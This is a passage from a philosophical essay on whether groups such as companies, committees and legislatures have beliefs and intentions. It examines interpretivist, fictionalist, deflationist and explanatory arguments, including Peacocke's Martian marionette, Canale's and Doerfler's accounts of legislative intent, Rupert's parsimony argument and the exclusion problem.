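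However, what we already know varies from person to person. An engineer can predict a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, while other people may find the ascription useful. Dennett's reply to Nozick suggests a better test, whether talk of beliefs and desires captures a regularity that other descriptions miss. The lectern fails this test because it has no such regularity to capture.

Dennett grants the thermostat a few very thin beliefs. They are thin because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little to make its states about heat in particular. He then imagines giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job and reinterpret its states, until we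 can say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. Ford is much closer to the enriched device than to the simple one. Its forecasts draw on dealers' reports, surveys and fuel prices, and it would be very hard to interpret them as being about anything but vehicles.

Christopher Peacocke's counterexample is more difficult because the behaviour in it is as rich as a person's. He imagines a human body with no brain, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of how a typical human with a given history would respond to a given stimulus, so the body behaves in every situation just as a human would. We could predict it as well as we predict our neighbours, but Peacocke thinks it is a marionette with no attitudes.

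In *Mind Re-ascribed*, Mölder defends a form of interpretivism that does not rely on an ideal interpreter. He answers examples like Peacocke's by arguing that our everyday practice of ascribing beliefs already limits what we can ascribe them to, and excludes things with empty heads. This rules out the marionette but helps little with groups. If believers need something in their heads, companies don't qualify. If they only need to be things that people ordinarily credit with beliefs, companies do qualify, but a sceptic about group belief thinks that this ordinary practice is mistaken or not literal.

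Byrne's *Interpretivism* questions the example. Byrne thinks our considered opinion of the body's mind should stay the same if we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the body's skull. So neither the distance nor the Martians should matter, and it is less obvious that a body with an unusual computer in its head has no beliefs. Byrne adds that an interpretivist who still agrees with Peacocke can let the interpreter know certain inner facts, such as that someone is a hollow shell. Outward behaviour would then no longer be enough for belief, which would narrow interpretivism but not refute it.

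### Humanity and the gods

For more than a century, an observer who supposed that humanity intended to warm the planet could have correctly predicted that people would dig up more coal, drill for more oil and clear more forest. But hardly anyone thinks that humanity is an agent, let alone one with this aim.

List and Pettit's standards of rationality help to exclude humanity. It also closes coal plants and signs treaties to limit warming, which makes no sense if it wants a hotter planet. But companies are inconsistent too. An oil company might support a carbon tax through one trade association and oppose it through another. To exclude humanity and keep the company, an interpretivist has to look at what happens when someone points out the conflict. The company has a board that can choose between the two policies, while humanity has no procedure for choosing.

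An interpretivist can also reject this particular ascription without extra standards, by asking what humanity would do in other circumstances. If someone invented a cheap source of clean power, an agent determined to warm the planet would look for another way to heat it, but humanity would probably use the new power. The suggestion that humanity wants cheap energy passes this test, so the rationality standards are still needed to reject it. Even then, we could predict much the same behaviour from the fact that billions of separate people want cheap energy.

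Tollefsen also considers Davidson's requirement that a believer produce speech we can interpret. This excludes humanity as a whole, which makes no statements, and a flowerpot that "wants" to stay where it is, Tollefsen's own example of something interpretivists should not count as a believer. But it also excludes dogs and babies, and it includes Peacocke's marionette, which talks as well as anyone. Tollefsen's other requirements are that a group be unified enough and behave in complex ways over time. These fit companies better, though both are matters of degree and will leave borderline cases.

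Levy, in *Can Fictional Superhuman Agents have Mental States?*, argues that Tollefsen's reasoning extends to gods. People say that gods want and decide things, just as they say that China does, and both ways of talking help them make sense of events. When Levy raised this at a conference, Tollefsen replied that groups exist and gods do not. Levy thinks an interpretivist can't rely on this reply, because interpretivism is meant to start from how we ascribe attitudes, not from a prior view of what exists. Levy also compares gods to legal fictions. On this view, both groups and gods depend on the stories people tell about them and on the institutions that act in their name. Levy accepts that gods may have mental states in the same sense as groups do, and does not treat this as a reason to reject interpretivism.

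Tollefsen could give a better reply by asking whose behaviour the ascription predicts. If worshippers think their god wants an offering at harvest time, we can predict that they will bring one. But we predict this from the worshippers' beliefs about the god, so an atheist can do it just as well. For the ascription to predict the *god's* behaviour, something like rain would have to follow the offering reliably. The case therefore shows that interpretivists need a system whose own behaviour they can predict. Ford seems to qualify, since it sells vehicles and pays wages, but a sceptic will say that here too we are only predicting the behaviour of people who act in Ford's name.

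### The driver and the car

Sceptics have developed this thought into two challenges, which are meant to work even if interpretivism is true of individual people. The target challenge compares a company to a car. We can predict that a car will stop at red lights and speed up when the traffic thins, but we do not conclude that it has beliefs, because the driver is responsible for what it does. Similarly, if Ford's executives are responsible for what Ford does, then someone who predicts that Ford will cut its prices is really interpreting the executives.

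This principle needs a restriction, because a person's neurons are responsible for what she does, and we don't conclude that we are really interpreting her neurons. The sceptic can restrict it to cases in which whatever is responsible is itself a thinker. Byrne points out that a similar condition would cause trouble in the Mars case. The interpreter would have to find out whether the Martians were thinkers, but they might be the marionettes of Venusians, who might be the marionettes of Plutonians, and so on. But nobody doubts that a company's executives think, so the sceptic can use the restricted principle for companies.

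Tollefsen's prediction about Ford would still hold if its president resigned, but this proves little, since a new driver would also stop at red lights. Comparing a company's plans with a car's destination shows more. If someone else takes over a car that was heading for Leeds, we no longer have much reason to expect it to arrive there. But if shareholders replace a board that has decided to close a plant, we still have some reason to expect the closure. The sceptic can answer that the new directors will read the minutes and adopt the plan themselves. That is probably how it happens, but we can predict this only because we know what the company was already planning.

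In another case, the Navy's rules require it to fire although no officer personally thinks it should. The sceptic has a good answer here, which is that the officers also believe they should follow the rules, and this belief is enough to predict that the Navy will fire.

Groups with nobody in charge, such as a commune that decides everything by consensus, might seem to escape the challenge. The sceptic replies that if we know little about what the members want, we cannot predict the commune, and if we know a lot, we are just predicting the members. But we can also use the commune's past decisions as evidence. If it has refused every developer who offered to buy its land, we can predict that it will refuse the next one, even if we have no idea who lives there now.

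The predictive power challenge applies Dennett's reply about the lectern to groups. Once we know what Ford's executives believe and want, we can predict what Ford will do. We gain nothing by ascribing the same attitudes to Ford, so Ford is no more a believer than the lectern is.

This assumes that we start by knowing about the members, and often we don't. The car dealer who predicted Ford's prices had never met anyone on its board. Dennett imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid KGB agent. Even if we knew almost nothing about the particular people involved, we could predict at once that the president would consult the cabinet, that the Secretary would lose his duties during an investigation, and that newspapers would print editorials about it. The sceptic can rightly say that we are still relying on assumptions about typical officials. But we base many of these assumptions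 on the officials' jobs, which we understand partly by knowing what the organisation is trying to do.

Many combinations of managers with different opinions could have led to the same price cut. Someone who knew every executive's mind and predicted the cut by following each manager could miss what these combinations have in common, much as Nozick's Martians would miss what all the different ways of placing the same order have in common. If being able to predict Ford's behaviour from its executives' minds makes Ford's beliefs redundant, the sceptic has to explain why being able to predict the executives' behaviour from particles does not make their beliefs redundant too.

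The parallel is imperfect, because the Martians attribute no beliefs to anyone, while the sceptic attributes them to individual people instead of to Ford. A handful of executives are also far easier to follow than trillions of particles. Treating a group as a single agent may save almost no effort with a committee of three but a great deal with a large company. The predictive power challenge therefore probably limits interpretivism about groups to those that are easier to predict as a whole than member by member, but it doesn't refute the view.

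### Rival interpretations

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" around various animals and noting when the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the speaker's answers support "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" equally well. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would first have to work out how the speaker says "same", and she could keep the rabbit-part translation by changing how she translates that expression too.

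Quine held that only observable behaviour and its circumstances determine what words mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he therefore concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, which is a stronger claim than saying we could never find out.

Davidson extended the argument to belief. An interpreter must work out what someone means and what she believes at the same time, and can adjust one to compensate for the other. If a zoo visitor points at a leopard and says "What a fine cheetah", she may have mistaken the animal, or she may use the word "cheetah" for leopards. Davidson thought the indeterminacy was harmless because two sets of ascriptions could both be right, just as 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius are the same temperature.

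Dennett thinks this comparison makes the problem look too easy, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about the general pattern of her beliefs but not every detail. When their predictions differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and each treats their own mistakes as noise. Brown may even correctly predict Ella's suicide when Jones does not, yet Jones's interpretation may be just as reliable in the long run. In that case, Dennett says, no deeper fact settles which of them has described her real beliefs.

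Dennett does not think that every interpretation is defensible. To maintain that someone did not know a gun was loaded, an interpreter might have to suppose that she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then add a story to explain that mistake. He also thinks that radically different interpretations of a person will hardly ever work equally well in practice, just as a long message in code almost never has two solutions that both make sense.

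Ties may be easier to find with companies. Suppose an airline keeps its fares low on several new routes. One analyst thinks the airline wants more market share and expects to lose money for years. Another thinks it wants a quick profit but is too optimistic about demand. If passenger numbers are disappointing, the second analyst expects fares to rise and the first does not. But if the airline then raises fares on only some of the routes, the analysts' predictions may remain equally accurate, and on Dennett's view there may be no fact about which of them is right.

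This does not refute interpretivism. Byrne notes that an ideal interpreter can report that it is indeterminate whether someone has a certain belief. The interpretivist has to give up the assumption that there is always an answer, and a realist who wants every company to have definite intentions may not like that.

Two readings can also tie when one attributes belief and the other acceptance. We can predict that Ford will discount its large vehicles equally well by supposing that it *believes* buyers are turning away from them or that it merely *accepts* this as a basis for action. Philosophers who think that groups only accept things can therefore adopt a weaker interpretivism, on which anything predictable as a rational agent has beliefs or acceptances. Tollefsen has suggested in reply that accepting a claim involves believing it to some degree, but this is hard to maintain because people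 often accept a premise purely for the sake of argument.

A more promising reply seems to be that belief and acceptance lead to different behaviour over a wide enough range of situations. A barrister may accept in court that her client is honest but refuse to lend him money. If Ford said in wage negotiations that demand was falling, but planned its factories on the assumption that demand would rise, we would have good reason to think it accepted the claim only for bargaining. If it relied on the claim everywhere, and dropped it when the sales figures changed, its behaviour would look like belief. Someone who still denies that this is belief, perhaps because Ford feels nothing, is rejecting interpretivism and no longer arguing that groups fail its test.

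### Two committees with the same five members

A more elaborate version of Gilbert's two committees creates a problem that further observation from outside would not solve. A philosophy department draws five names from an urn to form its teaching committee, puts them back, and draws five again for its public engagement committee. By chance, it draws the same five people. The committees consist of nothing but their members, so if we count only what the members do to the outside world, the committees behave identically.

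If the teaching committee emails everyone an article about teaching, the email's signature may show which committee intended to send it. But suppose the committee decides to play a prank, and its members hide alarm clocks set to go off during lectures. The way they buy and hide the clocks doesn't show which committee intended the prank, although the members remember which meeting they decided on it at.

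An interpretivist can answer that the two committees have different dispositions. If the head of department demanded an explanation, the members would say that the teaching committee was responsible. So suppose also that, under the university's rules, each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, a member announces that a coin toss will decide what the committees intend. If it lands heads, each will intend to dissolve itself, and if it lands tails, each will intend to dissolve the other. It lands heads, and both committees cease to exist.

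Tails would have ended both committees too, so the outcome does not show what they intended. Their dispositions before the toss don't settle it either, because the intentions depended on the coin, and after the toss the committees no longer exist to have dispositions. But the five members know that each committee dissolved itself. A functionalist can explain this by how the members' deliberations connected each intention with one committee's representation of itself, but an interpretivist who looks only at outward behaviour seems unable to.

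The interpretivist could say that there is only one group, but the committees have different duties. Denying that the committees had intentions is also unattractive, because they are ordinary committees that behaved rationally and issued statements. If they have no intentions, few groups do. The interpretivist could instead count the members' discussion as outward behaviour, but then little would separate interpretivism from functionalism.

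A more defensible reply is that it is indeterminate which committee intended what. The members would object that they were there and know what happened. They do know how the coin landed and what the speaker had said it would mean, but it is a further claim that this gave the committees one pair of intentions rather than the other. An interpretivist who already accepts some ties can accept one here, where the intentions lasted only a moment and either pair would have had the same result. The reply is harder to accept in the case of the prank, if we suppose that the members would never reveal who planned it, whatever anyone asked or offered them. It still seems that the teaching committee planned it and the public engagement committee did not. For anyone who shares that judgment, the example defeats the strict version of interpretivism, on which only outward behaviour and dispositions determine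 what a group intends.

Corver's internalist version can give the expected answer, because its interpreter starts with what the members believed and intended. But in the coin case, the committees would have acted the same way whichever pair of intentions they had. The interpreter would therefore have to decide from the evidence about the members alone, which would make Corver's version hard to distinguish from functionalism.

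## Group attitudes as a useful fiction

A fictionalist would not find the two committees and the coin puzzling. Arthur Conan Doyle never specified Sherlock Holmes's blood group, and nobody thinks more research would reveal it. If committees have intentions only in a useful story that people tell about them, that story may also leave open which committee intended what.

Fictionalists hold that "Google believes that open source is good" ascribes a belief to Google and is not literally true, but that people can say it without asserting that it is literally true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism* (2007) distinguishes this claim about language from the claim that the things in question do not exist. Someone who thinks there are no group minds and wants everyone to stop talking as if there were is not a fictionalist.

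Ludwig also denies that there are group minds, but he looks for a hidden logical form that makes sentences about groups literally true. Forrai illustrates the alternative with talk of "the average star". We could look for a new analysis that makes such a sentence true, or we could accept that its apparent form is its real one and that it is not literally true. The second option doesn't require anyone to give up a belief, because nobody ever believed in an average star.

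### Make-believe and the silent prefix

One version of fictionalism compares talk about groups to a children's game. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) gives the example of cops and robbers, where "Mary has a gun" may be right if Mary is holding a twig and wrong if her hands are empty. Doerfler suggests calling such statements apt or inapt instead of true or false. Whether a statement about a company is apt depends on things like board minutes, budgets and contracts, just as the statement about Mary depends on the twig. A reporter who writes that the company intends to close a plant joins in a pretence that the company is a person, and uses it to tell readers about real decisions.

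On the other version, the reporter's sentence is short for "According to the company story, the company intends to close the plant." The longer sentence can be literally true, just as it is literally true that, according to Doyle's stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street. The philosopher Richard Joyce objects that this confuses telling a story with describing one. A novelist who writes that the detective opened the door is not reporting what the novel says. This reading also makes the reporter's sentence about a story, when a worker at the plant wants to know about the plant.

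The make-believe version avoids these problems but seems to bring fictionalism close to Ludwig's view. On both views, someone who says what a group believes or intends conveys facts about people and what they have decided. But Ludwig has to say which facts the sentence reports, whereas a fictionalist needs only some such facts to make the pretence apt and may be unable to list them.

It is also unclear whether anyone is pretending. Hermeneutic fictionalists say that speakers already use sentences about group attitudes as part of a fiction, while revolutionary fictionalists say that they ought to. The hermeneutic view, if right, answers Tollefsen's complaint that journalists and lawyers would otherwise be spreading falsehoods. But children stop pretending when their game ends, and there is no comparable moment when a reporter stops treating the company as something with plans. The philosopher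 Kendall Walton replies that speakers can take part in a pretence without actively pretending, much as we speak of the sun rising without picturing it in motion. The revolutionary view does not depend on what speakers have in mind, but it implies that many of them have said false things, though this matters less if what they said was apt.

### A pope, Hobbes and three kinds of fiction

In the 1240s Pope Innocent IV argued that the Church should not excommunicate a corporate body such as a cathedral chapter, because it was only a *persona ficta*. The Latin can mean either a feigned person or a made one. Realists can accept that people make companies, so they need to reject only the first meaning.

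Hobbes developed the idea in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought almost anything could be a person "by fiction", even a bridge or a hospital, if someone such as an overseer had the authority to speak for it. In the same way, a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise one representative, though the unity belongs to the representative and not to the crowd.

Pettit distinguishes three ways of treating group agency as a fiction, which Moen summarises with an advocate of each:

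- **Expressive fiction:** group talk is a convenient way of describing members. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin used it only for brevity, and Quinton thought it metaphorical.
- **Pragmatic fiction:** the group's attitudes are really those of whoever represents it, as Hobbes held. Calling the group an agent gives its decisions more weight and legitimacy.
- **Theoretical fiction:** a theorist models the group as an agent to explain or predict events. Scholars of international relations may say that one country's "desire" to cut defence spending depends on its "belief" about what a rival will do, usually without supposing that either country is really an agent.

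Hobbes allowed the representative to be an assembly, but Pettit replies that the discursive dilemma leaves an assembly with no ready-made voice to authorise. Its members have to construct one, and he concludes that the resulting group agent is real.

That conclusion needs a further argument. The writers of a television series also revise their scripts to keep a character consistent, and they may settle on lines that none of them first proposed, but the character remains fictional. Pettit could answer that a company's constructed voice guides what the company does, while the character does nothing outside the series. This is a good answer, but it depends again on his conditions for agency.

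### Pretending that a statute has one author

Courts often interpret a law by asking what the legislature intended. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* (Poslajko 2025) discusses *United Steelworkers v. Weber*, in which the US Supreme Court had to decide whether private companies could run voluntary affirmative action programmes. The Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination against any individual because of race, but the court allowed the programmes on the grounds that Congress had intended the Act to help non-white Americans.

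Hundreds of legislators with different aims can vote on a single law. In his chapter of *Collective Action, Philosophy and Law*, edited by Marques and Valentini (2022), Damiano Canale accepts that they must share some intentions to enact it, but denies that they form a single body with one definite message. He thinks officials who appeal to the legislature's intention are playing a game of make-believe, often without realising it. They read the statute as if one rational, coherent and morally good author had written it.

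The rules of the game restrict what lawyers can argue. For example, suppose a lawyer reads one clause of a statute in a way that defeats the purpose of another. The lawyer cannot defend this reading by pointing out that different factions wrote the two clauses, because the imagined author would not have contradicted herself. Lawyers can still disagree about what the author intended, but according to Canale, they are really disagreeing about how best to serve values such as consistency, justice and fairness.

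Doerfler argues that courts cannot just stop talking about intention. For example, the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 US law, requires the president to stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this removes the limit. Readers immediately see that the declaration has to come after the forces go in, because they understand that the law is meant to limit the president's power.

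Doerfler asks us to imagine a generic author, less admirable than Canale's, about whom we know only that she wrote the statute in its actual context. A claim about Congress's intention is apt if we would make the same claim about her. Since a statute addresses citizens as well as officials, the context includes only what both can be expected to know. Courts that look beyond the text and other formal materials may therefore have as much reason to consult news coverage as to consult a committee report that few citizens have seen.

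The choice of imagined author could affect a case like *Weber*. A generic author who banned discrimination because of race might have meant the ban to cover everyone equally, while an author we assume to be just might have wanted to allow programmes that help people who have suffered discrimination. If Congress had no intention on the point, judges cannot use its intentions to choose between these authors. A fiction can constrain legal argument once lawyers have agreed on it, but they need other reasons for adopting that particular fiction.

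Poslajko supports fictionalism about legislatures by attacking the strongest form of realism, arguing that legislatures are not complex enough to have irreducible attitudes. Even if this is right, it may not apply to companies. Doerfler thinks a company's members share an intention to leave legal strategy to its chief lawyer, so the company can intend to settle a lawsuit because that lawyer does. Members of Congress have made no similar agreement to let a bill's sponsors decide what it means. Someone can therefore consistently be a fictionalist about Congress and a realist or a reductionist about companies.

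### The firm as a nexus of contracts

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling defended a similar view of companies in a 1976 article. They describe the firm as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts between individuals. Employees sell their labour, lenders provide money in return for interest, and shareholders have a claim to whatever is left. Jensen and Meckling compare a firm's behaviour to a market's. The price of wheat results from many people's dealings, and we do not suppose that the wheat market has motives.

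Their approach explains a company's apparent motives by the incentives of the people involved. Suppose a company's founder values a grander office at $80,000, but it would cost the company $100,000. While she owns the whole company, she bears the whole cost and does without. If she sells 40% of the shares, her part of the cost falls to $60,000, and she has a reason to order the office. Investors who foresee this will pay $40,000 less for their shares, so she bears the full cost anyway and is $20,000 worse off than if she had kept the old office. So she would gain from a contract that stopped her from ordering it, provided the contract cost less than $20,000 to write and enforce.

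An outsider might say that the company was tempted by luxury and then resolved to control its spending, but the explanation involves only the founder, the investors and a contract. Economists still treat firms as single actors with preferences, because tracing every contract would be too complicated. This is fictionalism if they regard the single actor as a pretence, and reductionism if they think each statement about a firm is short for a longer one about contracts. The nexus theory can be read either way.

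Employees usually sign contracts with the company, not with its shareholders or with one another. This is a difficulty for the theory, because if the company is only a meeting point for contracts, it is unclear who the other party is. The law treats the company itself as the other party, a legal person that can own property, owe money and go to court.

Pettit concedes that the corporation in this legal sense is a juridical fiction, but distinguishes it from the organised group that operates through it. For example, a lawyer can register a company with no staff or plans, and that company can own a ship the same week. One organised business may also operate through fifty such companies. Even if the legal person is a fiction, the people who plan and act together in its name might still form a group agent.

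### Can a fiction explain anything?

Pettit also objects that group attitudes cannot be fictions because social theories need them and because we cannot infer them from the members' attitudes. Poslajko answers that fictionalists can accept both points. They do not have to restate talk about groups in terms of individuals, and they can grant that such talk helps to explain what happens, since they deny only that it is literally true.

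Other sciences use falsehoods in this way. Physicists often calculate the speed of ocean waves as if the water were infinitely deep. The result is accurate because the water is deep compared with the distance between the waves, so a fact about the real ocean explains the fiction's success. Fictionalists about companies should likewise be able to explain, at least in outline, what it is about the people in a company that makes the fiction work. If they cannot, its success starts to look like evidence that it is true. Moen tries to give such an explanation by arguing that individuals remain in control of what their group decides.

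### Deflationism and the price of a mind

Deflationists avoid this burden because they think a company's beliefs can exist without explaining anything. They follow the philosopher Amie Thomasson's account of social groups. On her account, the Supreme Court exists because the conditions for using the term "Supreme Court" are met, and nothing more is required. *The Easy Approach to Group Agency* extends this method to agents. If a court overturned a ruling, it follows from the meanings of the words that a group acted, and so that group agents exist.

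Thomasson has not applied the method to group minds, but it extends naturally to Google's beliefs. A realist who thinks that Google's beliefs have effects has to explain what they add to the effects of its employees' beliefs. A deflationist can ignore that question and ask whether we are willing to accept the consequences of saying that Google has beliefs.

Critics worry that deflationism makes it too easy for group minds to exist. Thomasson also thinks that fictional characters exist, as abstract things that authors create. If Google's mind exists only in the sense that Gandalf does, deflationism may seem to offer little more than fictionalism. The comparison is misleading because Gandalf has opinions about the ring only according to the book. Readers who accept that the character exists do not think it really has opinions. A deflationist can therefore accept that Gandalf exists, deny that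 he believes anything, and still hold that Google has beliefs.

The easy inference is a bigger problem. By the same reasoning, "The bond market judged the budget harshly" would show that there is a market that makes judgments. To avoid this conclusion, a deflationist has to say that the sentence about the market is figurative and the sentence about the court is not. But a large part of the original dispute was about whether sentences about groups are literal. Ordinary criteria may not settle it either, because the same person may say that a company believes its product is safe and, when pressed, that a company cannot really think.

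### Real blame for a fictional intention

Suppose a chemical company dumps solvent in a river to save the cost of disposal. Many people would say the company is to blame because it did this on purpose. Tollefsen argues that holding an organisation responsible for an act presupposes that it literally intended the act. If that is right, fictionalists will struggle to justify blaming the company. Pretending to rob someone in a game doesn't make a player guilty of robbery, and it is hard to see how a fictional intention could make anyone really guilty.

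A fictionalist can reply that a company may be responsible without having intended anything. Gibson, in *Fictitious persons and real responsibilities* (1995), proposes modeling corporate responsibility on tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, rather than on criminal law. On this model, a company can be responsible for harm if its working environment encouraged or allowed negligence, even if nobody in its decision-making structure had malicious intent.

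This makes the company answerable for the damage, but it does not distinguish deliberate dumping from a careless leak. The fictionalist can draw that distinction using the facts that make the fiction apt. In the dumping case, managers compared the cost of disposal with the likely fine, while in the leak case, nobody checked a valve. The managers' comparison could justify a heavier penalty for the company, and the managers themselves are to blame in the ordinary way.

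Cases in which no individual is much to blame are harder. Perhaps a buyer chose the cheapest disposal firm, as the rules required, while complaints about the river went to an office that the company had closed. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that holding certain groups responsible in their own right can avoid some "responsibility gaps", in which the individuals' responsibility falls short of the harm. A fictionalist can support making the company pay and change its rules, but cannot say that it literally deserves blame for its indifference. One could accept that nobody is to blame for some harms, as with an earthquake, but that is less convincing if the complaints went unanswered for ten years.

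Realism does not automatically justify blame either. List and Pettit's robot has beliefs and desires, but nobody would blame it for breaking a glass. List therefore limits responsibility to groups that are *moral* agents, which takes more than having attitudes. *Responsibility of Groups* argues that groups can be fit to be held responsible, but only in a weaker sense than individuals. On this view, the criminal law's combination of a guilty act and a guilty mind does not fit groups.

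Tollefsen's argument does not refute fictionalism if we need only a weaker kind of responsibility, because we can then hold a company responsible without presupposing that it literally intended the harm. Moen can therefore doubt that group agency helps to explain anything without denying that we may be right to hold some groups responsible. But people who are angry with the chemical company often want more than compensation and new rules. They think the company itself deserves condemnation. A fictionalist has to tell them that a company is not the kind of thing that can deserve it, much as Innocent IV told those who wanted to excommunicate a cathedral chapter that it was not the kind of thing that could be excommunicated.

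## Does explaining a group's behaviour require attitudes of its own?

Managers at the chemical company compared the cost of disposal with the likely fine, and then had the solvent dumped in the river. Their beliefs and desires seem to explain why this happened. If so, saying that the company itself wanted to save money seems to add nothing to the explanation.

### The argument from parsimony

Parsimony is the rule that we should ascribe no more mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. For groups, it leads to the following argument:

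1. We should believe that groups have attitudes of their own only if those attitudes help to explain something, or if we have other evidence of them.
2. The attitudes of individuals, together with the documents and equipment they use, already explain everything that groups do.
3. We have no other evidence that groups have attitudes.
4. So we should not believe that they do.

List and Pettit accept the rule, and they criticise other philosophers for ascribing agency to groups too freely. But they reject the claim that individuals' attitudes explain all of a group's behaviour. Some fictionalists also reject that claim but still deny that group attitudes are real.

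Rupert, in *Against Group Cognitive States*, defends a version of the argument. Suppose people say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and it then hires a programmer called Sally. She receives an offer letter, a key to an office and a salary from an account in Microsoft's name. Members of a hiring committee voted for her, and someone in human resources sent the letter. Rupert thinks that what these people thought, said and wrote explains everything that happened to Sally, so an intention of Microsoft's own would add nothing to the explanation. Written policies do not change this, because individuals have to write, read and decide to follow them.

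The obvious reply is that neurons explain everything Sally does, yet we don't conclude that she has no beliefs. Rupert answers that we have independent evidence of individual minds, since each of us has some access to our own. He also distinguishes between two uses of parsimony. We have good reason to accept beliefs and desires, because psychologists describe patterns that neuroscientists cannot easily express. But we should not add more beliefs and desires to explain what the existing ones already explain. Similarly, a detective who can show that two burglars emptied a house has no reason to suppose there was a third, but she would still explain the burglary in terms of burglars rather than particles.

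Rupert looks for a stronger case in research on how animals find food. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, a population of birds will often divide between the sites in roughly those proportions. The flock can appear to solve a problem in this way without representing anything. A single great tit also divides its visits in proportion to the food it has found at each site, so a hundred of them will produce the same pattern. This is convincing about birds but weaker evidence about companies, because companies, unlike flocks, have records and procedures for noticing that their decisions conflict.

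Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, reply that explanations without group attitudes are not really simpler. If simplicity depends on how many kinds of thing an explanation mentions, an intention of Microsoft's adds no new kind, because psychologists already recognise intentions. If it depends on length, the group explanation may be simpler, since "Microsoft consulted its records" is much shorter than an account of which employee opened which file, what she understood and whom she told.

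Group attitudes do seem to increase the number of things we say exist. Sprevak and Statham answer that the number of beliefs is already unlimited. Someone who believes her house has six rooms is also disposed to agree that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on, and adding to an infinite total does not make it larger. But the same reasoning would let us credit every lectern with beliefs without increasing the total. A sceptic can also count believers instead of beliefs, and Microsoft would be one more believer.

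Their better answer is that Rupert's explanation already includes Microsoft's departments, rules, records and lines of authority. A realist who says that this structure works as a mind is redescribing something Rupert accepts, without adding to it. The redescription still has to be correct, and Sprevak and Statham deliberately set that question aside. Parsimony therefore settles little until we know whether the group-level description captures anything a member-by-member description misses.

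### Programming for an outcome

Pettit argues that it does, using an idea he developed with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule cracked the glass by striking a weak point, but we still say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling. The water's temperature made it almost certain that *some* molecule would hit the glass hard enough to crack it. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programmed for" the cracking, and the molecule produced it.

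A company's intention to close a plant could programme for the closure in the same way. One manager gives notice to the landlord and another cancels the steel deliveries. If the second manager falls ill, her deputy cancels them. While the intention is in place, someone will probably take these steps, although the intention doesn't take them itself.

Pettit has three replies to the charge that group attitudes are redundant. One is that these attitudes stay constant while the individual facts behind them vary. The company may intend all year to close the plant, even as directors retire, managers change jobs and the plan moves from one department to another. Someone who traced every email would know how the plant came to close, but might not realise that it would still have closed with other people in charge.

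He also argues that this constancy arises because groups are under pressure to be consistent. A company that trains new staff for a plant it is about to close wastes money, and lenders will stop trusting a company that keeps reversing its decisions. Members therefore look for inconsistencies and correct them, and groups that fail to do so tend not to last. This pressure favours combinations of individual attitudes that fit what the group has already decided. For example, a manager who would like to keep the plant open must still draw up the redundancy list, or the company will give the job to someone else.

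Pettit's remaining reply is that we deal with groups by taking them at their word. A trade union negotiating over the plant asks what the company has promised, points out that the company's latest plan breaks that promise, and threatens to strike. The union may know nothing about what each director privately thinks, and finding out would not help it much. It is holding the company to a position and expects a response.

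These replies do not all support the same conclusion. The union's behaviour shows that we can deal with a company, but that may not make the company an agent. In *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, Botting accepts that groups are real if we can manipulate them, but denies that a group can be an agent in its own right. Pressure explains why a stable pattern exists, but Rupert can say that it acts on individuals, such as the manager, who draws up the list because *she believes* the board has decided.

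The constancy of group attitudes is the most serious challenge to Rupert. He answers that a pattern is distinctive only if the lower level can describe it no better than as an odd assortment of facts. Neuroscientists may be able to replace "she believes it is raining" only with a long, untidy list of brain states. But the many ways of closing a plant can all be described in the same individual-level terms, as people with authority over the plant carrying out a decision to close it. This is a good answer, though it works only if the decision stays in force when those people change. The individual-level description then has to include the company's records and rules as well as what its current members think, as in the case of the new directors who had not yet read the minutes.

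Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, objects instead that someone who argues that we need group minds to explain social events should be able to name a theory that uses them and is clearly better than its rivals. Physicists can do this for some of the things they believe in. Social scientists have plenty of theories that mention only individuals, and Pettit does not say which theory he has in mind. Tollefsen urges social scientists to accept explanations that cite group attitudes, but many of them already work without these.

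Roth thinks Pettit's argument may really be practical. People who run a company together have to keep its decisions consistent if they want to achieve anything, whatever social scientists conclude. This argument doesn't need a successful theory, but Pettit then has to explain why it is rational for a director to act on a conclusion she rejects. And if the members' own actions fully explain why the company is consistent, treating the company as a further thinker may count the same attitudes twice.

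### What is left for the group to cause

That last worry resembles an old problem about minds and brains, known as the exclusion problem. If a state of my brain is enough to make my arm move, and my decision to move it depends entirely on that brain state, the decision seems to add nothing. Similarly, if the attitudes and actions of a company's members are enough to close a plant, the company's intention seems to have no effect. The same reasoning would threaten many ordinary explanations, such as the explanation that a flask cracked because of the temperature of the water.

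List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, answer that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. In simplified form, this requires two things:

- if the cause is present, the effect occurs;
- if the cause is absent, the effect does not occur.

The exact state of everyone involved in closing the plant, down to who sent which email and when, was enough to close it. But if that exact state had not occurred, most likely someone would have sent the email an hour later, or a deputy would have sent it, and the plant would still have closed. The exact state therefore fails the test, while the company's intention passes because the plant would have stayed open without it.

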